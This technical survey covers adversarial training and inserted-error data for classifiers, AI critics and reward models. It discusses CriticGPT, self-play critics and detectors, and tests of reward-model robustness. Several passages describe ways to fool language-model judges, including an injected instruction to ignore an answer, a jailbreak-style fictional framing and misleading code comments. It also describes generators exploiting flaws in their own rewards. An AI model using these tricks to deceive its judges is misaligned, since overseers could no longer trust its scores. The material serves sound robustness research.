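Training against one kind of attack also helped against the others up to a limit of 4. At limits above 8, it kept helping against the same kind for a while but weakened the classifier against the rest. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have chosen a limit of 16 and missed the decline.

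Limiting the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel raised the unforeseen score to 50.7. Training against both kinds together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Randomly mixing distorted copies of training images, with no search, raised another classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Variety can therefore help without a search for the worst case, but it helped much less than searching did.

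More recent work also finds partial transfer. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning improved classifiers' handling of structural changes but not of changes in colour. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 training configurations that used one kind of attack, testing them on ordinary images, three kinds of attack and common faults such as blur. With full fine-tuning, the rankings on different tests had an average correlation of about 0.8, so a configuration that did well on one test usually did well on the others. All of them could still lose accuracy on an unfamiliar change, because the correlation only shows that the same configurations lead. On two of the six datasets, the best configuration stayed above 80% on every test.

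### Image classifiers in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with normally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks, with the same pixel limit that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. The best normally trained classifier scored 99.5% on ordinary images. Across four benchmarks, adversarially trained classifiers lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, depending on the benchmark, relative to normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. About half of these comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, and the range is 4 to 14 points when only exact matches are counted.

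A stronger search during training does not necessarily make a model much more resistant to attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 comparison in which allowing larger changes late in training lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised accuracy under the standard attacks only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

In theory, the loss of accuracy need not be large. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that sufficiently flexible classifiers can resist changes of size ε while their decisions stay geometrically close to those of the best possible classifier. The distance is at most proportional to ε or to √ε, depending on how smooth the best classifier's boundary is. But a boundary that moves a short distance can still cross many examples, so this result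 does not refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

Training at larger scale improves accuracy under attack but takes much more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under attack by training on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. With a ten-step search, each training update took about nine times as much computation as a normal one. From fitted curves, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

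To check whether the attacked images still matched their labels, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 images that had fooled the team's best network. By the team's criteria, 727 of these, or 28%, no longer fitted the original label. For 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people had chosen the same "wrong" label, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Excluding the 727 images raised the network's score to 79.49%. The labellers were few and not independent, but the result suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from bad labels rather than bad classifiers. Preliminary results indicated that the search can also create mislabelled images during training.

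### Replacing words

Text doesn't allow the same gradual search. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word one hundredth of the way from "may" to "will". Gradients can help identify which words matter, but the program must still choose a real word and test it.

A typical word-substitution program first deletes each word in turn to see which ones most affect the classifier's confidence. Starting with the most influential word, it tries substitutes from a thesaurus or a language model and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It continues until the verdict changes or no candidates remain. For a 30-word text with ten substitutes per word, this takes at most 330 trials, whereas testing every combination would take about 10³¹. The shortcut can miss combinations that are damaging only together. (A program can also leave the choice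 to a person, as did the tool that suggested words to Ziegler and colleagues' contractors.)

More seriously, the search tends to select edits that change the correct label. Suppose a hospital summary says "the drug prevents strokes" when the report supports only a reduction, and the judge gives an 80% probability that the summary is faulty. Replacing "prevents" with "averts" might lower this to 74%, and replacing it with "reduces" might lower it to 15%. The program chooses "reduces" and records a success. But the edited sentence is accurate, so the judge was right to lower its estimate. If the developer keeps the label "faulty", the judge will learn to reject a correct summary.

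Cases where the judge is right to change its verdict can make up most of the recorded successes, even when they are rare among the candidates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 substitutes change the correct verdict. If the judge recognises 30 of these and wrongly changes its verdict on 19 of the other 950, the search records 49 successes, and the judge was right in 30 of them. If a better judge recognises 45 and errs on only 5 of the other 950, the search records 50 successes, and the judge was right in 45. Relabelling therefore becomes more important as the judge improves. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing a similar effect in images, where attacks on a robust network fool people more easily than attacks on an ordinary one.

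### Learning to paraphrase

A developer can train a language model to write misleading versions of texts instead of running a new search for each one. Researchers have trained such adversaries against both classifiers and reward models. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) present TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via RL), an adversary for classifiers. They chose to paraphrase whole sentences because substituting words or characters permits little variety and often makes text incoherent.

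They first trained FLAN-T5, a language model, on about 77,000 pairs of sentences with similar meanings but different wording. They then used reinforcement learning to reward paraphrases that misled a classifier while keeping the meaning. For an original *x* with label *y*, the reward for a paraphrase *x*′ is

$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x')\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x')$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*′) is the classifier's confidence in the original label. MI, or mutual implication, is the average of two scores from another model: how strongly *x* implies *x*′, and how strongly *x*′ implies *x*. A further penalty discourages the paraphraser from moving too far from its starting point. The researchers discarded paraphrases with an MI below 0.5, added the rest to the training data with the original labels, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

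The paraphraser can get a higher reward by changing a sentence's meaning if the change lowers the classifier's confidence enough. A faithful paraphrase with an MI of 0.95 that leaves the classifier 90% confident gets a reward of 0.525, while one with an MI of 0.5 that cuts the confidence to 10% gets 0.70. An MI of 0.5 can mean that one sentence fully implies the other but not the reverse, as when an edit changes "the drug may prevent strokes" to "the drug prevents strokes".

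Kassem and Saad tested five classifiers on film reviews, news, hate speech and offensive language. On ordinary test data, adding the paraphrases raised accuracy in 19 of the 23 comparisons they reported and lowered it in four. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +2.8 percentage points, with an average of about +0.5, so some may reflect chance variation between training runs. On adversarial paraphrases, the improvements were larger:

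| Classifier | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-base | 34.84 | 42.28 |
| BERT-large | 41.51 | 44.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 37.27 | 43.41 |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.27 | 49.22 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 34.66 | 47.82 |

It is less clear that targeting the classifier's weaknesses improved ordinary accuracy. The researchers also tested the paraphraser as it was before reinforcement learning. On the two datasets where enough of this earlier version's output passed the filter, accuracy with the two versions differed by at most 0.7 points in all nine comparisons, and it was higher with the targeted version in seven. Paraphrases aimed at one classifier also usually helped the others, which suggests that they added useful variety or exposed weaknesses that the classifiers shared.

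Altered examples can also end up with the wrong label. Three people checked 100 altered film reviews from TPRL and two older methods, one that imposes a new sentence structure and one that imposes a new style. The sentiment still matched the original in 72% of TPRL's 36 reviews, 51.5% of the 33 with a new structure, and 32.2% of the 31 with a new style. With only 36 reviews, TPRL's true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. TPRL's automatic MI score averaged about 90% across all the datasets, which gave little sign that more than a quarter of its reviews might have the wrong label.

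If the adversarial test contained the same share of wrong labels, a perfect classifier would score about 72% on it. Some of the improvement in the table could also come from classifiers learning to keep the old label when an edit changes the meaning, a fault BERT developed after training on synonyms alone.

A developer can avoid much of this by searching only among edits whose effect on the correct verdict is easy to check. The hospital's program could start with summaries that doctors have confirmed as sound, replace one figure with one that contradicts the trial report, and keep the versions that the judge still passes. The search would then favour errors the judge misses over edits that make a faulty summary true. But it would find only wrong figures, so the hospital would still need other edit families.

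## Inserting subtle errors into answers a model wrote

A person who understands the subject can insert errors that an automatic search over figures or synonyms would never produce. In 2024, OpenAI had people insert such errors to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the study by McAleese and colleagues no longer shows what models can do. It is still a useful example of the method because the edits started from real outputs and the researchers tested the critic on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

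CriticGPT is a model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique made up of comments, each attached to a quote from the answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write critiques that a reward model scores highly. The inserted bugs made it easier for people to label the reward model's training data.

### From a real answer to ranked critiques

The seeds were answers from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python code, and used the largest block of code in each. Contractors then did the following:

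1. Edit the code to insert a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Run an existing critic on the altered code three times and check that it misses the bug at least once. If it never does, insert a trickier bug.
4. Read four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own description.
5. Rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed another serious problem, made a trivial complaint or invented a problem. Then rank the four by overall quality.

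In the paper's example, a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT wrote `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates a new empty list *n* times. The altered version was `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it *n* times. With *n* = 3, both versions print `[[], [], []]`, so a reviewer who ran the function and looked at the result would not notice the bug. But if the user appends 5 to the first list, the original gives `[[5], [], []]` and the altered version gives `[[5], [5], [5]]`. One critique in the paper's illustration objects only to the function's name and misses the bug.

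In step 3, people search by hand for errors that the current judge overlooks. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The rule is also lenient, because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. A critic that finds a certain bug 80% of the time has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of doing so, and many bugs that the critic usually catches would therefore pass. Because OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice, much of the data targeted ChatGPT's weaknesses and much targeted those of an early CriticGPT.

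Collecting the data took several months. The paper describes altered answers as the large majority of the training data, but its token counts imply a closer split of about 7,300 altered answers to 5,700 unaltered ones.

### Why OpenAI edited real answers

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI give several reasons not to rely on contractors comparing critiques of unaltered code. Many answers contain no serious bug, so a critic has nothing important to find. When there is a bug, contractors may miss it and fail to mark down a critique that also misses it. They may also be unable to check an obscure claim, and may prefer the critique with the better style.

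An inserted bug gives the contractors who rate critiques one serious problem that every good critique should mention. They agreed more often on whether a critique had caught this bug than on whether it was complete or contained invented problems. When the code was a poorly rated real answer with no bug description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and came with a description of it.

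Editing ChatGPT's own answers kept most of each example on-policy. An existing collection of bugs would also have supplied known errors, but in code unlike ChatGPT's. The description may not cover every bug, however, because the original code may contain others the contractor didn't notice. A critique that reports one of these may be mistaken for a false alarm.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

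The researchers tested the critic on two sets of code. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained natural bugs, in answers where an earlier rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT also missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training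 computation to match it.

The preferences on natural bugs were weaker:

| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred (%) | 69% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 62.8 | 60.5–65.1 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 60.4 | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7 | 59.6–65.8 |

A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side. The more common 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide, and all three would still exclude 50%.

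CriticGPT faced stronger competition on natural bugs, because people found them easier and wrote complete critiques of them more often. Its drop from over 80% to 63% against contractors therefore does not prove that it was worse at finding natural bugs. The set also left out natural bugs that people tend to miss, because it included only bugs that a person had already caught.

The comparison with ChatGPT gives better evidence that the skill only partly transferred. Without an extra search step, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this partly to CriticGPT's greater caution and partly to its shorter training. But they also found that the edits had taught it to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom inserted. A hospital whose doctors mostly altered figures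 when inserting errors could likewise end up with a judge that stops mentioning omitted side effects.

For a closer comparison, the paper also tests a version of ChatGPT trained on less data, for about as long as CriticGPT. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's critiques were more complete and less prone to false claims. The critique data therefore helped with natural errors when the two models had similar amounts of training.

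In another experiment, critics trained only on critiques of unaltered answers did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. GPT-4 rated the critiques using the questions that human raters had answered, and the paper gives no human ratings or exact scores for this experiment. The researchers suspect that the reward model was poor because raters disagreed about unaltered code. If so, much of the benefit of altered code came from telling raters about a bug, and natural bugs with good descriptions might have worked as well. The experiment can't settle this, because removing the altered answers removed both the bug descriptions and many of the serious bugs.

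CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. Researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, then asked people to review those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of the reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique found such a problem 6% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers behind the first one.

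A test on programming contests was less successful. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The faulty solutions were ChatGPT's own failed attempts at hard problems.

### Invented problems and nitpicks

CriticGPT invented problems and made trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did, at a rate described in the paper as "still quite high". One published critique contains both a useful and a useless comment. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly warned that a similarly named folder would pass the check. It also objected that the code opened files only for reading, although the user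 had not asked for anything else.

A critic can catch more bugs by making more claims, and some of the extra claims will be false. OpenAI managed this trade-off with a search at the time of use. The program makes the critic quote a piece of the answer, which forces it to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats the process until it has 28 critiques. It then chooses the critique *c* with the highest value of

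$$r(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.6. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the program chooses the short critique. With λ = 0.2 they are 1.4 and 1.6, so it chooses the long one. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less suspicious without retraining it.

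Nobody knew which CriticGPT setting would be best for training ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading CriticGPT's false claims, which can harm training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts removed many of the bad comments and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. But McAleese and colleagues did not train one policy with the critic's help and another without it, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They acknowledge that a critic could instead introduce consistent biases into the labels.

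### From human editors to trained ones

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were unlike natural ones, being more severe on average and harder for people to find. Still, small models trained to spot altered code struggled to do so. The researchers proposed training models to insert the bugs, which they thought would plausibly bring the errors closer to the assistant's usual output.

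Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a "sneaky" prover to write whole solutions that were incorrect but looked right, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). For some of their own test data, Recchia and colleagues instead prompted models to introduce flaws, then had experts review the results and sometimes rewrite them. Their review made the data more reliable, but experts cannot check the thousands of new errors that a training run may need.

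*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to what OpenAI had proposed, but for mathematics instead of code. The name stands for self-play critic. In self-play, a model improves by competing against a copy of itself or against another model that is also learning. In SPC, a "sneaky generator" alters one step of a real solution, and a critic tries to tell whether the step is correct. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model.

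### How the self-play critic works

Before the competition, Chen and colleagues taught each model its role by imitation. The generator studied 13,000 examples of how to turn a correct step into an incorrect one. The critic studied 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts matched human labels. A round of self-play then runs as follows:

1. Three ordinary language models solve mathematics problems. The program takes correct solutions, mostly to problems that the model solves in one or two of four attempts, and picks a random step from each.
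2. The generator chooses one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step. For example, it might change "*x*² = 9, so *x* is 3 or −3" to "*x*² = 9, so *x* is 3".
3. The model that wrote the solution continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The program accepts the alteration as an error only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do.
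4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, and writes a short critique ending in a verdict. It also judges unaltered correct steps, so it cannot succeed by rejecting everything.
5. If the critic catches the error, it receives a reward of +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The generator is also penalised for alterations that fail the test in step 3.
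6. Reinforcement learning updates both models from the recorded results.

The first round produced 6,400 training examples for the critic and 6,000 for the generator. Half of the critic's examples were correct verdicts and half were incorrect. The generator's examples were split evenly among successes, errors that the critic caught, and alterations that failed the test.

The test in step 3 replaces the human label. It measures whether a step causes the solver to fail, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. If the solver recovers from a real error, the program discards the error. A true but unhelpful step may also cause the solver to fail. If a harmless rewrite left the solver with a 50% chance of success, four continuations would all fail about 6% of the time. A hospital would need a different test for its summaries, because a summary has no final answer to check.

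Self-play improved the generator only when failed alterations were penalised. The generator derailed the solver in 21.5% of attempts after imitation alone, and in 33.6% after two rounds of self-play. In a trial without the penalty, the rate fell to 12.1% after one round.

### Did the critic improve on real errors?

Chen and colleagues found that training on inserted errors helped the critic with errors that language models had made by themselves and people had marked. On ProcessBench, which they reduced to 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after the first round and 77.7% after the second. A prompted reasoning model of the same size scored 75.2%.

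The first round accounts for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained, and it used the generator as it was after imitation, before any learning from the critic. The second round added only 0.9 points, with roughly twice as much training data. The experiment is good evidence that inserting errors and testing them against a critic helps, but weak evidence that the generator needs to learn from the critic.

Results on two other tests show why the average can mislead. One test uses held-out steps from PRM800K, the human-labelled solutions used to create the imitation data. The other, DeltaBench, uses longer reasoning.

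| Test | Stage | Correct steps accepted (%) | Faulty steps caught (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PRM800K | Before self-play | 67.8 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| PRM800K | After round 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| PRM800K | After round 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| DeltaBench | Before self-play | 45.9 | 64.0 | 54.9 |
| DeltaBench | After round 1 | 68.4 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| DeltaBench | After round 2 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 |

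On DeltaBench, the average rose because the critic accepted many more correct steps, but its false negative rate also rose, from 36.0% to 47.2%. Self-play therefore made the critic less useful on that kind of reasoning for a developer who mainly wants to catch errors.

The choice of opponent also affected the critic's score. The once-trained generator won only 13.2% of its games against the once-trained critic, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers then matched the same generator against the original critic. It won 32.5% of the time, and training on those games gave the final score of 77.7%. The researchers suggest that the critic learned little new from the one-sided games and may have overfit.

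### Does the generator need to keep learning?

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Hallucination Self-Play*. Their detector decides whether a document supports an answer, which is close to the hospital judge's task. Their generator writes a whole unsupported answer instead of editing a real one, so its examples are further from on-policy data.

One detector was trained against a generator that kept learning and another against a frozen generator, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. Both detectors started with an average score of 82.5 on 11 tests. After one round, the detector with the learning generator scored 83.8 and the one with the frozen generator scored 83.3. After two rounds, the scores were 84.4 and 73.6. On summaries of meetings, the detector with the frozen generator fell from 84.4 to 62.6 between the first and second rounds. The frozen generator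 was therefore almost as good as the learning one in the first round but harmful in the second. Stopping after one round would have left its detector about one point below the other detector's final average.

A generator that learns will also exploit mistakes in its own reward. Yang and colleagues ran the detector ten times on each generated answer and calculated

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = 0\\ 1 - a & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

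where *a* is the share of runs in which the detector called the answer unsupported. The formula takes for granted that the answer really is unsupported. If the generator writes an accurate answer and the detector wrongly rejects it once in ten runs, the generator earns 0.9, and the accurate answer enters the training data with the wrong label.

The researchers therefore gave a reward only if the answer left out the known correct answer or mentioned a name that was absent from both the question and the document. The generator then learned to refuse or write trivial answers, so they added a penalty for doing either. When they checked ten generated answers by hand, nine were truly unsupported with all the rules in place, and none were with the first two rules removed. With only ten answers, the true rate under the full rules could still be below 60%.

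### Difficult errors can be unrealistic

Rewarding a model for fooling a critic makes its errors hard to detect, but OpenAI's proposal was meant to make them natural. Research on code repair shows that these two aims can conflict. That research is only indirect evidence about critics, because the opponent in it is a model that fixes bugs rather than one that judges code.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to insert bugs into correct programs and to repair them. Automatic tests could confirm that a program was broken, but not that anyone would plausibly have written the bug. The model steadily got better at repairing its own bugs during training, but its performance on realistic ones rose at first and later fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited.

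To correct this, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs from four sources. They gave the bug inserter a bonus for edits that resembled these bugs and mixed the reference bugs into the repair training. The table shows the share of bugs that each version repaired on 127 held-out tasks.

| Source of the bug | Ordinary self-play (%) | With reference bugs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inserted by people into correct code | 63.7 | 65.0 |
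| A model's faulty code, edited by people | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Natural errors by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 29.1 | 36.1 |

The largest gains were on models' natural errors, the kind a judge of model outputs has to catch. The gain on bugs inserted by people was fewer than two tasks. The bonus alone raised the average to 30.9% and the mixing alone to 29.5%, so most of the benefit required both. Even 50 reference bugs helped. But the reference bugs came from the same sources as the test bugs, and a developer without a sample of real errors could not copy the method.

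Instructions to the inserter also affect what it produces. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model asked only to insert bugs tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo past changes recorded in the project's history, gave better training data. Rewarding it for bugs of suitable difficulty was almost no better than rewarding it for any valid bug. The researchers suspect that a single noisy success rate carries too little information about what made a bug hard.

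Wei and colleagues also reused the model's failed repairs as new bugs. These are closer to natural errors, because the model made them while trying to write correct code. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a model to write software tests, avoids deliberate insertion, warning that engineered bugs could teach the model to detect artificial flaws. It instead selects programs that another model got wrong on its own. This works only where an independent check can identify the wrong programs. The hospital has no such check, which is why it needs a judge.

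Even valid, realistic errors may be too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model make four attempts at each of 63 tasks with inserted bugs. It failed all four attempts on 47 tasks and succeeded on all four on three. Their training method relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so the model could learn nothing from these 50 tasks, 79% of the total. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. Training on demonstrations from such a model and choosing tasks better raised the first model's score on a standard repair test from 27.7% to 31.7%.

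A critic trained in the same way would also learn nothing from a complete blind spot, meaning an error that it missed in every attempt. Yang and colleagues give the generator no reward for such errors, because they want errors that are hard to detect but that the detector can still sometimes catch. A classifier trained on labels can learn even from errors it always misses. If doctors have confirmed that a summary is faulty and the classifier is confident that it is sound, the loss is large and therefore produces a large correction.

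## Training a reward model on edited answers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and each edit creates a pair from the original answer and its edited copy. Developers still have to decide how the loss should constrain the two scores and how much the copy may differ from anything the policy produced.

### What one edited pair changes

Suppose the hospital's reward model scores the correct summary 2.1 and the copy with the wrong stroke rate 2.0. The pairwise loss is −log σ(0.1) = 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 for equal scores. An accuracy test would count this pair as a success because the correct summary scores higher, but the scores imply only a 52% probability that it is better. If training widens the gap to 2.0, the loss falls to 0.127 and the probability rises to 88%.

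The gradient of the loss shows what the model learns on the way. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, write it out for a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features φ:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the weight on a feature changes in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. If both answers have the same value for a feature, its weight does not change.

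Say the features are length in hundreds of words, the number of precise figures, and the number of figures that contradict the trial report. The edited pair differs only on the last of these, by −1. An ordinary pair might set a 150-word summary with six correct figures against a 50-word summary with two figures, one of them wrong. The differences are then +1, +4 and −1, and the model learns to value extra figures four times as fast as it learns to penalise a contradiction. From the edited pair it can learn only about the contradiction. (In a neural network the features themselves change during training, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

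Learning slows as the gap grows. If the weight on contradictions starts at −0.1 and moves by the full gradient each time, the first step widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.575, but passing 2.0 takes eight steps in total. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, and a misplaced decimal can end up lowering a summary's score as much as an invented side effect does. A developer who wants scores to reflect severity also needs pairs that rank one error against another.

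### Rewordings that reverse a ranking

A reward model should also keep its ranking when an edit changes nothing important. To test this, Wu and colleagues took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and altered them in 28 ways. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate natural noise such as typing errors and machine translation, and nine target code, mathematics or safety. Most change both answers, so the better one should still score higher even if the edit makes both look worse. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

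The researchers tested ten reward models that were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows how far accuracy fell for the least and most affected models under eight of the alterations. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Alteration | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| Append a made-up Twitter handle | −9 to 2 |
| Delete one random word from the question and each answer | −1 to 4 |
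| Shorten the names and spacing in code | −3 to 18 |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | −1 to 23 |
| Paste the better answer above the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 to 43 |
| Append the wrong code after the correct code, where it never runs, and vice versa | 17 to 78 |
| Wrap a dangerous request in a fictional story about an amoral computer | 1 to 79 |
| Label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of wrong code "good" | 35 to 86 |

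Under the last alteration, one model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its ranking of the code depended almost entirely on comments that don't affect what the code does. Paraphrasing, a milder change, lowered the accuracy of one model with 8 billion parameters from 91% to 75%. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations, so a leaderboard based on unaltered data may not identify the most dependable model.

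Nobody tuned these edits to a particular reward model. Wu and colleagues expect that a targeted search would cause larger falls.

### Three ways to train on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained reward models of their own on HelpSteer2, a set of conversations in which people had given each answer numerical ratings. With a rating *s* for each answer, the standard loss is the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

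A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote a paraphrase *ỹ* of each answer. One way to use it is data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as a further training example with the same rating:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2$$

The alternative penalises any difference between the two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The researchers set α to 10. If people rated an answer 3.0 and the model scores the original 2.8 and the paraphrase 2.2, the standard loss is 0.04, the augmented loss is 0.68 and the penalised loss is 3.64. If the model scores both versions 2.0, the augmented loss rises to 2.0 and the penalised loss falls to 1.0, because the two scores are equal, though both are wrong. A model that gave every answer the same score would incur no penalty. Only the first term of the loss, the error on the original answer, prevents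 this, which may be why the penalty reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

The results on RewardBench's four subsets were as follows. "Chat Hard" contains conversations in which the worse answer is wrong in a subtle way.

| Subset | Training | Unaltered (%) | Altered (%) | Fall (points) | Fall on other edits | Fall on paraphrases |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
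| Chat | Augmentation | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmentation | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
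| Safety | Penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Augmentation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 5.5 |

The penalty gave the smallest overall fall in accuracy from unaltered to altered pairs in every subset, but this fall can also shrink because accuracy on unaltered pairs gets worse. On Chat Hard, it shrank by about 8 points, from 16.6 to 8.7. Roughly half of that came from better accuracy on altered pairs, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The rest came from worse accuracy on unaltered pairs, which dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one on both kinds of pair, and its fall was smaller only because it lost more accuracy on unaltered pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains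 no explicit safety examples. But HelpSteer2 also contains no explicit code or arithmetic, and accuracy on altered reasoning pairs still improved.

They consider accuracy on altered pairs a better measure of quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. That argument applies more to leaderboard entries than to these three models, which learned to score answers from HelpSteer2. The lost accuracy is a real drawback for a developer whose reward model will mostly score ordinary answers.

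The benefit carried over to edits that were absent from training, such as pasted answers and added comments. A stronger penalty also made the model steadier when the better answer appeared above the question. Surprisingly, on Chat Hard and Reasoning, the penalty clearly reduced the drop on other edits but hardly changed the drop on paraphrases, the only edits in the training data. The gains on other edits therefore did not simply come from learning to handle paraphrases. The penalty may have made the model's scores less sensitive to wording in general, though the experiment does not test this. Such a change could also make a model less likely to detect a wrong number.

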